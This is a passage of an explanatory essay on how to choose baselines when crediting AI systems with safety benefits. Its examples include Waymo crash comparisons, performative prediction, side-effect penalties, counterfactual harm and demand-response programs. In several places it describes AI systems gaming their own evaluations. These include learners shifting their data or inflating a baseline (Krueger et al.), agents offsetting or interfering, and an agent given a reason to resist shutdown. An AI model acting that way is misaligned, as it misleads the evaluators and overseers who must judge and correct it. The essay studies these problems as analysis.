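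This works only for differences that the data capture. The estimates of miles driven are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark is too low if the taxis do more of their driving late at night than people do, and too high if they do less. It is also too high if the taxis use easier streets within an area.

An independent study gives some support to Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a comparison with human crash data from the same cities and years. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of any kind that a reasonable person would report to the police. The second reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in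 Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted, but the two analyses nearly agree on injuries.

It is less clear which year's human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. Waymo's (2025) release notes list data files with "2022benchmark" in their names, even for crashes in 2025. But Waymo (2026) said in a June blog post that it had compared its cars with human drivers "over the same period". The file names and the blog post are hard to reconcile unless the company has since changed the benchmark year.

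The year of the human driving data matters because driverless cars may affect how people drive. Data from 2022 mostly predate any such effect, but they become outdated as roads, cars and habits change. Current data avoid that problem but include any effect the driverless cars have had on human drivers.

People seem to drive differently around Waymo's cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from the cars' sensors to study drivers who change lanes in front of another vehicle. They found 706 of these lane changes in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of a Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of a human driver. When they compared only vehicles traveling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 meters.

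Drivers may be taking advantage of a car they expect to give way, or they may correctly judge that it will brake reliably. The maneuvers are also less dangerous than they seem from the gaps alone. The car cutting in was usually moving faster than the Waymo, so the distance between them was growing. Gaps of less than 5 meters were also rarer in front of a Waymo, at 9.1 percent of maneuvers against 14.4 percent.

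Any crashes that result from these smaller gaps appear in Waymo's record and make its measured performance worse. In the notation of the first section, they raise Y but not B. The comparison should include them because they are a real effect of putting the cars on the road.

Crashes between other vehicles are harder to count. To match the police data, Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car. Suppose human drivers have 400 crashes over 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars have 10 over 10 million miles. At the human rate, there would be 40 crashes over those 10 million miles, so Waymo is credited with preventing 30. Now suppose Waymo's cars also brake abruptly and cause 5 crashes between other vehicles, beyond those that human drivers would have caused in the same way. The true reduction is then 25, but the human total rises to 405, the updated benchmark rises to 40.5, and Waymo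 is credited with preventing 30.5. A benchmark from an earlier year would remove the extra 0.5, but Waymo's count would still leave out the 5 crashes its cars caused.

The error goes the other way if driverless taxis replace the most dangerous drivers. Suppose people drive 100 million miles in a city. Drunk drivers account for 10 million of those miles and have 10 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 2. The taxis take over 5 million of the drunk drivers' miles and have 3 crashes in total. Drunk drivers would have had 50 crashes over those miles, so the taxis prevented 47. Comparing the taxis with the average human rate before they arrived, 2.8 crashes per million miles, gives an estimate of only 11 prevented. The estimate falls to 9 if the comparison uses the human rate after they arrived, which is about 2.4 because people now drive fewer miles drunk. Waymo can't correct for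 this, because nobody has good local data on how many miles people drive drunk.

Some taxi miles may replace no driving at all. If a passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the counterfactual for that trip includes no car crash. Waymo's net effect on crashes therefore depends on the share of its own miles that replace human driving. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, the service prevents crashes on balance if that share is at least 18 percent. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80 percent, which it considers unrealistic, but that threshold is relative to all driving rather than to Waymo's own miles.

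That condition seems easy to meet, so Waymo probably does prevent injury crashes, but how many is less certain. Waymo calculates that it has prevented 841, assuming that every mile it drove replaced one driven by a human. If only half did, the figure would be about 330. Waymo's miles include trips without a passenger, though human taxis make such trips too.

### Predictions that change what they predict

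Machine learning researchers study a general form of this problem, which they call "performative prediction". For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because it leads drivers to take other roads. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought economic forecasts would always change the outcomes they were meant to predict.

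Morgenstern's conclusion was too pessimistic, because a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. Suppose that when an app forecasts a delay of x minutes, enough drivers avoid the road to make the actual delay 30 − x/2. A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 15, but a forecast of 20 leads to a delay of 20. Later scholars argued that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

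The standard measure of a model's error in this setting is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model, z is a case it is given, and ℓ is the size of its error on that case. E is the average, and D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once people are using the model. In ordinary machine learning, D is fixed and θ affects only the error on each case. Here D also depends on θ, so a model can reduce its average error either by predicting better or by changing the cases it has to predict.

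An AI system can get a better safety score relative to people by causing less harm or by increasing the harm that people cause without it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change the environment and developers train the next model on the resulting data. It says that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, which seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. But a developer who has released a system widely can't assume that data collected afterwards show the world as it would have been without the system.

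### Rival systems and marginal risk

Some AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release, consider "marginal risk". This is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other tools, including rival models. The approach is sound because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

But each release can make the next one look safer. Suppose a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task using internet search alone. Each new model adds 4 points to that chance, and every developer's limit is 5 points above the chance with existing tools, including earlier models. The first model raises the chance to 14 percent, the second to 18, and the fifth to 30. Every release stays within the limit, but together the five triple the novice's chance of success. If the limit had been 5 points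 above internet search alone, the second model would have exceeded it.

The baseline is correct, but the developers changed the true counterfactual by making the fourth model available. A novice would now have a 26 percent chance without the fifth model, so the fifth adds only 4 points.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make a rapid race to the bottom less likely. But if several developers have similar clauses, each can make a small adjustment in response to the last,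 and each adjustment may seem insignificant by itself. Developers revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed since.

The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described such a drift, but interviews can't show how much any one release contributed. It would help if developers reported each model's risk against two references, one current and one from a fixed date. In the example, the fifth model's report would then include both the 4-point and 20-point figures.

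### The system's own record

Comparing a system with its own past avoids the problem of finding similar people or rivals. It still depends on consistent records.

A change in reporting rules can look like an improvement in safety. Until June 2025, US regulators required companies to report every driverless car crash that caused property damage. Under the new rules, companies can leave out some crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage. A company's count of minor crashes could fall without any change in how its cars drove. Waymo said in its release notes that the new figures would not be comparable with the old ones or with any human benchmark, and that it would stop publishing the comparison.

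A recent change can also be hard to see in a long record. Waymo's headline figures combine all its driverless miles, including those driven by older versions of the software. The total grew from about 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 79 percent. Waymo defends pooling the miles because smaller samples give less certain results, and it evaluates new software separately before release. It also publishes older versions of its data, so outsiders can calculate the change from one release to the next.

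Both problems can arise without the system doing anything. But an AI system that learns from its own results might learn to change the data that evaluators use to judge it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would do this when their designers had not meant them to.

Krueger and colleagues tested programs that chose repeatedly between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting raised a program's reward by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next, so a program that always cooperated averaged half a point more per round than one that always defected. The researchers trained the programs to consider only the immediate reward, so they should have defected every time. Cooperating resembles inflating a baseline, where a customer accepts a small loss now for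 a larger gain later.

With ordinary training, the programs defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the programs often learned to cooperate. No program was looking ahead, but those that cooperated got higher scores, so selection kept them. Q-learning, another common training method, led to cooperation in three of five runs without such selection.

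The researchers also simulated a news recommender that was scored on how accurately it predicted which articles users would click. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase this shift even when the goal stays the same. It can't show that real recommenders shift users' interests, because the researchers built the shift into the simulation.

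Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one program's sacrifice would go to another. The method mostly worked in the simple tests but not for the recommender.

These were small programs in artificial settings, and the result is now six years old. Much of the later work on performative prediction addresses a different question. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding methods that produce models that do well on the data resulting from their own use. A model that has learned to make its own cases easier could meet that standard.

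No published evidence shows that a deployed AI system has inflated a safety baseline on purpose. The closest demonstration is Ellman and Xiao's battery controller, which ran only in simulation and did not involve safety. In the colonoscopy, software and driving studies, people's behavior changed the comparator or could have changed it.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can seldom check. In the IIHS study, Waymo was the only driverless-car company that had published its cars' mileage. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for the others, so they could not tell whether those rates had been unusually high in the period later used as the baseline.

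## Choosing the reference for credit and blame

Even if every company published its mileage and every hospital published its records, evaluators would still have to choose what to compare an AI system with. AI safety researchers faced this choice when trying to train agents to do a task without causing damage along the way. They had to define the comparison exactly because it was part of the agent's reward.

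### Penalizing side effects

Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it crosses a room. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will walk into it. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers penalize it for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step a total reward of

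r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline in this work is a whole state of the world instead of a number. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward any other way.

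Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

| Baseline | The state s′ |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step, and then done nothing |

They built small simulated worlds to show how these baselines can go wrong. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal and can take either of two equally short routes, one of which knocks the sushi off the belt. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so under the starting-state baseline the agent receives a penalty once the person eats. It avoids the penalty by taking the route that knocks the sushi off. Blocking a change that the agent did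 not cause is called interference. The inaction baseline prevents it here because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation and penalizes the agent for it at every step. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the vase off, collecting the points, and putting it back on the belt to break. Undoing its own useful work in this way is called offsetting. The starting-state baseline causes no trouble here, because it leads the agent to keep the vase from breaking, which the designer also wants.

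The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing in its next step, so the baseline also contains an intact vase.

The experiments mostly supported this. Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0, for interference or offsetting, to 1, for the behavior the designer wanted, and averaged 20 runs. In the sushi world, agents with the starting-state baseline scored 0 if the penalty depended on how much damage they did. A cruder penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state and so received the maximum penalty whatever it did. In the vase world, of eight versions of the penalty tested with the inaction baseline, five led to offsetting and one did so some of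 the time. The other two ignored any change that the agent could reverse, so there was no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt and nothing to offset. The stepwise baseline worked with every version in both worlds.

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing two projected futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action and does nothing afterward. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

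The agents in these experiments computed the baseline with a perfect simulator, which no evaluator of a deployed system has. The failures are still informative because they come from the choice of baseline, not from errors in estimating it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline and the ordinary inaction baseline both treat inaction as harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car will probably crash if the agent driving it on a highway does nothing. The problem is worse for the stepwise baseline, because the car is already moving at every moment. But the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver on the road.

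If the baseline includes a crash, smaller harms also go unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The same reference inflates credit. If a company's software is driving 1,000 cars and all of them would crash if it stopped, the company could claim at any moment to be preventing 1,000 crashes, however badly the software drives.

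Lindner and colleagues also argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline, with its projected futures, penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it gives the agent no reason to close it. People want the agent to undo the steps it took along the way, such as opening the door, but not the purpose of the task, such as saving a vase from the belt. None of the three baselines distinguishes between the two.

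One proposed solution is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done. An agent that earned points for every minute the vase stayed safe would not put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, because its reward continues after the task is finished. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and that designing a safe one for tasks like driving is an open problem.

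*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes two possible references: a world where the agent never acted and a world where it stops acting now. Measuring impact against the first can lead an agent to reverse changes it made long ago, which may do severe harm if people have since made decisions that depend on them. Measuring against the second brings back the problem of the crashing car. The paper suggests a compromise, in which the agent compares its plan for a limited period with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then close the door it opened this morning but would not undo work it did last year.

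Later work has mostly left the choice to the designer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with one baseline action that the designer picks. In *RLVP* (2026), agents that received a penalty but no reward for results completed no tasks in any run, because the safest policy was to do nothing useful. The paper recommends penalizing what an agent does and never what it fails to do.

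Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to using the world without the agent as the reference. They call an agent's performance detrimental if people end up worse off than if nobody had deployed it. To distinguish a catastrophe from a minor harm such as a broken vase, they add a much lower reference, the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want. Suppose a city is worth 100 to its inhabitants without the agent, and would be worth 20 if nothing in it served their preferences. An agent that reduces the city's value to 60 has eliminated half of the difference between the two references.

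The comparison begins when the agent becomes available. If an earlier AI system has already damaged the city, its successor is held to a lower standard. The same thing happened in the last section, when developers measured each model against the previous ones.

### The but-for test and counterfactual harm

An evaluator judging an outcome afterwards has to make the same choice. The simplest method is the but-for test, which says that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The credit formula in the first section works this way. If the harm would have been the same either way, then Y0 = Y and the true effect is zero.

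The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that has to distinguish a refugee camp from a neighboring camp of rebels who are about to kill the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so by the but-for test the drone did not harm them, although most people would say that it did. A developer whose model helps an attacker could likewise deny causing harm if a rival's model would have given the same help.

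A net effect can also hide people whom the action hurt. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 20 of every 100 patients dead instead of 50, so both get credit for saving 30 lives. But Treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have lived without it, while Treatment 1 kills nobody.

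To separate these cases, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to each person with what would have happened under a default action. Let U(a) be how well things turn out for a person under the action taken, and U(ā) how well they would have turned out under the default. Then

harm = average of max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

benefit = average of max(0, U(a) − U(ā))

Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary average effect. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have an average effect of 0.3, but a decision-maker can give harm extra weight. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the drug's effect.

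These figures require knowing how each patient would have fared under both options, and no experiment can show that. A perfect trial of either treatment would find 50 percent survival without it and 80 percent with it. From those numbers alone, out of every 100 patients, the treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 who would otherwise have lived. To tell the treatments apart, doctors would need other evidence, such as signs that patients had died of an allergic reaction to the drug.

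The default also determines who can count as harmed. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares experts who use an AI system with the same experts working alone. By this measure, the system can cause harm only where the expert would have been right alone. If experts have lost skill through using the system, they would get fewer predictions right alone, so the measured harm falls.

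### Harm relative to a default outcome

Beckers and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an outcome that a person could reasonably expect, not an action. They write its value as d. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: the person's outcome is worth less than d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It is a strict harm if a third condition also holds:

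- H3: the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

Their idea of a cause is broader than the but-for test because it lets them hold other facts fixed when they ask what would have happened under the alternative. The rebels never attacked the refugees, because the drone struck first. If we hold the absence of a rebel attack fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so by their test the drone harmed them.

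The default outcome separates harming someone from failing to help. If a man decides not to give his friend a set of golf clubs, the friend is worse off than he would have been with them, but the friend had no reason to expect them, so H1 fails. Beckers and colleagues note that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a European country where they don't.

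### When the AI created the danger

For measuring safety impact, these definitions matter most when an AI system removes a danger it created. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence. The passenger, Bob, is injured, an outcome worth 0.5 on a scale where 1 is no injury. If the car had stayed in its lane, he would have been severely injured, an outcome worth 0. Now suppose the car had been speeding and could have stopped in time at a safe speed.

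| Action and alternative | But-for test | Counterfactual harm | Harm relative to a default of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering into the fence instead of staying in the lane | Prevented a severe injury | Harm 0, benefit 0.5 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Speeding instead of driving at a safe speed | Caused the injury | Harm 0.5, benefit 0 | Strict harm |

An evaluator can use any of the three methods to identify the speeding as the problem, but only by looking back far enough. An evaluator who examines only the last few seconds will credit the car with a rescue. Adding the two rows does not solve this, because the benefit of 0.5 and the harm of 0.5 cancel even though Bob is 0.5 worse off than he would have been in a careful car. The second row already includes the effect of the rescue, so the sum counts it twice. To get the right total, the evaluator has to count the speeding as a loss of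 1, for the severe injury it would have caused without the rescue, and then add 0.5 for the rescue.

The case is harder if the rescue succeeds completely. Suppose the car steers onto an empty shoulder and Bob is unhurt. His outcome is 1 with or without the speeding, so there is no harm under any of the methods. But the steering, judged by itself, has a benefit of 1. A company that earned credit for each collision its cars avoided could earn more by letting them speed.

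Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to the definition by Beckers and colleagues. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob has what he expected to have, so H1 fails and the definition treats the theft as harmless. Richens and colleagues avoid this conclusion by measuring only the direct effect of the theft. For them, the harm is the difference between what Bob has now and what he would have if Eve had still given him the money but Alice had not stolen from him.

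That solution does not work for the speeding car. If we keep the steering and remove the speeding, Bob is on the shoulder and unhurt, as he is now. Unlike Eve's gift, which has value even without the theft, a rescue has value only if there is a danger. Judging the speeding by its expected harm, before anyone knows how it will end, works better. If the car gets safely onto the shoulder in nine emergencies out of ten and Bob suffers the severe injury in the tenth, speeding has an expected harm of 0.1 in every emergency, including those in which nobody gets hurt.

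### Disputes over the default

Beckers and colleagues object that in the other definition, the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero, although the drug clearly hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and choosing it doesn't imply moral approval. An evaluator who wants to know whether the drug did harm should compare it with no treatment.

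In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues finds harm where there was none. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But the definition lets the evaluator hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, in which case the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This seems a serious problem for anyone who has to assign blame, because the verdict depends on a combination of events that could not have occurred.

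The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In the original car story, the collision was 8 seconds away and a driver needs 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the manufacturer gave the software only two options, to do nothing or to steer into the fence. Steering was the better one. Bob says he would have driven around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the evaluator adds that option and believes Bob, then steering into the fence was a strict harm. The manufacturer wrote the list of options, so it also influenced the comparison.

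Both groups of researchers describe this freedom to choose the default as a feature. They are right when people disagree honestly, because the definitions show exactly where they disagree. The freedom is much less attractive when the party being evaluated can choose the default after seeing the results. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts both kinds of definition to decisions by AI systems, and each version still needs someone to supply a baseline decision.

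Even a fixed rule for comparing two options can give inconsistent results when there are three. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with a hypothetical example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
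| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

In this example, the outcomes from worst to best are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent infection, and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A developer who compares each new version of an AI system only with the last one could similarly approve two upgrades in a row and end up with a system that leaves most users worse off than the original did.

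The circle arises because the rule counts how many people do better or worse but ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to assign each outcome a value and compare the averages. This always produces a consistent ranking, and a randomized trial can supply the data. But someone has to choose the values, and in this example different reasonable-looking values can produce any ranking of the three options.

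The choice of approach may make little practical difference in simple cases. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that people who use counterfactual definitions of harm and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. For an AI system, it seems sensible to rank the options by their average effects and to look separately for evidence that the system itself hurt people.

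### One ledger, four references

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the chatbot GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while the other two activities produced no such reduction. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube and makes little difference compared with a stranger. It might look harmful compared with an evening with friends, which the experiment did not include. Tappin argues that no reference is inherently more correct than another, and that each suits a different goal.

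Suppose an AI system watches a chemical plant for dangerous faults, and everyone knows the following monthly figures exactly. The plant had 10 serious incidents a month before the system arrived and 14 during a later reference period, when the system controlled the monitoring. It now has 9. Switching the system off today would raise this to 12, because the operator has cut its control-room staff. With a competent alternative system, there would be 8.

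| Reference | Incidents a month | Credit (reference − 9) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 10 | 1 | Was deployment worthwhile? |
| Reference period the AI controlled | 14 | 5 | None of these |
| Switched off now | 12 | 3 | Should the operator switch it off now? |
| Competent alternative | 8 | −1 | Did it meet the standard? |

The credit of 1, measured against the starting-state baseline, shows whether deployment was worthwhile if the plant would otherwise have stayed at 10 incidents a month. If the plant has grown and the old arrangements would now produce 13, the inaction baseline is 13 and the right credit is 13 − 9 = 4. A full answer also has to include the incidents added during the reference period. If that period lasted three months at 14 incidents a month instead of 10, it added 12 incidents, and the system would need a year to offset them at a reduction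 of 1 a month.

The credit of 3 is a good reason not to switch the system off tomorrow. But 2 of the 3 come from the staff cuts, much as the pharmacists' lost skill raised their system's credit. If the operator could hire and train new staff within six months, the number of incidents without the system would by then fall back to 10, and the system's credit to 1.

The credit of −1 shows that the system falls short of the standard. This does not conflict with the other two figures. The operator can be right to have deployed the system, to keep it running today, and to replace it with the alternative as soon as possible.

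The system gets a credit of 5 because incidents fell from 14 to 9, but no decision open to the operator leads to 14 incidents. The plant would not have had 14 if the operator had never deployed the system, and it would not have 14 if the operator switched the system off or bought the alternative. The 14 is only the number of incidents the plant had while the system was in charge. Using it as the baseline creates an error of 4, 2 or 6, depending on which of the three questions in the first section the evaluator meant to answer. The credit of 5 does not even show that the system has improved, because the system may have performed worse than it could during the reference period.

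Laws can leave this choice open as well. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the alternative to compare against. It could be no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person might have read. A court could reach different verdicts on the same chatbot depending on which alternative it chose.

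### Separating cause from responsibility

The ledger does not show how much credit or blame belongs to the system's developer, who wrote the software, and how much to the operator, who cut the control-room staff. To separate their contributions, we also need to know how many incidents the plant would have if the operator had deployed the system and kept its staff. Suppose that number is 7 a month.

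| | Staff kept | Staff cut |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 10 | 12 |
| With the AI | 7 | 9 |

In either column, the AI prevents 3 incidents. In either row, the staff cuts add 2. Together they take the plant from 10 incidents to 9. The developer can truthfully say that its system prevents 3 incidents a month, and a critic can truthfully say that the plant has improved by only 1. If the operator cut the staff because it had the AI, then the AI's total effect is 1 and its direct effect, with staffing held fixed, is 3. (The two effects need not separate so neatly. If the system worked well only with experienced staff beside it, the AI's effect would differ between the columns.)

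Responsibility depends on more than the causes these figures describe. The operator is responsible for the 2 extra incidents if it cut the staff on its own initiative. The developer shares that responsibility if it sold the system as a replacement for those staff. The table would be the same in both cases. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), which proposes a method for investigating automated decisions, calls responsibility "a higher-order property than causality". Its method examines what a system would have decided in other circumstances to help show what the system was trying to do.

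Even if an AI system caused a harm, using it may not have been wrong. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumor in a patient who then dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which was the best policy available. The hospital may owe the family compensation for a death that a doctor would have prevented, and still have been right to adopt a system that saves more patients.

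Lawmakers can assign responsibility without a complete causal account. According to Beckers and colleagues, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended making manufacturers, rather than drivers, legally responsible for crashes of self-driving cars. This places responsibility on the party that can change the software. For the plant's reference period, the same reasoning suggests holding the developer responsible if its training rewarded measured improvement, and the operator responsible if it chose that period knowing that the system could influence it. Training that removes the incentive would make reference periods influenced by the system rarer, but someone would still have to take responsibility for the 4 extra incidents a month.

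The parties can also settle the reference in a contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which presents a method for insuring the actions of AI agents, defines a side effect as a change relative to doing nothing, or to another default action named in the contract. The change must also be one that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse by itself. For the chemical plant, a contract could specify the staffing level to assume when estimating incidents without the system. That would prevent either side from picking a convenient reference after seeing the results, as Lincoln did when it called its generator "pre-existing" demand response.

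## Ways to keep the baseline out of the measured party's control

A contract can specify which reference to use, but someone still has to estimate its value. If the chemical plant's contract assumes full staffing, the estimate of incidents at full staffing may depend on logs that the AI system produced. Electricity programs have tried several ways to get an estimate that the measured party can't influence, and each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

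### A control group chosen at random

In November 2022 Great Britain's electricity system operator began paying households and businesses to use less electricity at peak times through the Demand Flexibility Service. It calculated each customer's baseline from their use over the previous ten weekdays, then adjusted it for their use earlier on the day they were asked to cut back. Jacob, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Demand Response on Energy Consumption and Economic Welfare*, mention reports that some customers used as much electricity as they could during the hours that determined the adjustment. The researchers found no widespread gaming among customers of Octopus Energy, the program's largest provider, but the operator dropped the adjustment for the next winter.

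The official method also made errors unrelated to gaming. If a customer used more than the baseline in a half-hour, the method recorded a cut of zero, so nothing offset the overestimates. Even customers who were not taking part in an event used less than their baselines 55 to 58 percent of the time. Jacob and colleagues concluded that the method overstated the program's cuts by about 13 percent. But they had to compare groups that were not randomly assigned, such as Octopus's own customers and those of a retailer it bought too late to invite them.

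Octopus used random assignment the following winter. Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026), in *Critical Peak Rewards*, studied 2.7 million customers, of whom 119,999 formed a control group. The rest received encouragement to sign up, and could then choose whether to take part in each of 16 events. People who choose to take part may differ from those who don't, so the fair comparison is between everyone who received encouragement and everyone in the control group. To get the effect on those who took part because of the encouragement, an analyst divides:

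effect = (average use in the control group − average use in the encouraged group) ÷ (share taking part in the encouraged group − share taking part in the control group)

Suppose control homes average 1.00 kWh during an event and encouraged homes average 0.97. If 15 percent of the encouraged homes take part and none of the control homes do, the effect is a reduction of 0.03 ÷ 0.15, or 0.2 kWh per participating home. This assumes that the encouragement changes electricity use only by getting people to take part.

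Bernard and colleagues found that these customers cut their use by 23.1 percent, which cost the operator £2,325 per megawatt-hour. An earlier version, *Measuring Large-Scale Energy Demand Flexibility* (2026), reported a cut of 28.1 percent among all participants. Two of the three researchers work for Octopus's parent company, and the third consults for its research institute. Random assignment gives them less room to choose a flattering comparison, but an analysis of the same data by an outside group would be more convincing.

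A household could not improve the trial's result by using more electricity on earlier days, because the trial compared two groups during the event. But the program paid each household for cuts below its own predicted baseline, so a household could still profit from inflating that baseline. The trial could show that the program had paid for larger cuts than households made, but not which households had inflated their baselines.

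An operator could instead pay the aggregator according to the difference in average use between participating and control homes, but this would give the aggregator a strong reason to interfere with the control group. Suppose there are 900 participating homes and 100 control homes. If one control home uses an extra kWh during the event, the control average rises by 0.01 kWh, and the aggregator's credit rises by 0.01 × 900, or 9 kWh. An aggregator that can charge batteries in the control homes could raise its credit far more easily that way than by persuading people to cut their use. The operator therefore needs to choose the control homes itself and keep the aggregator from controlling their devices.

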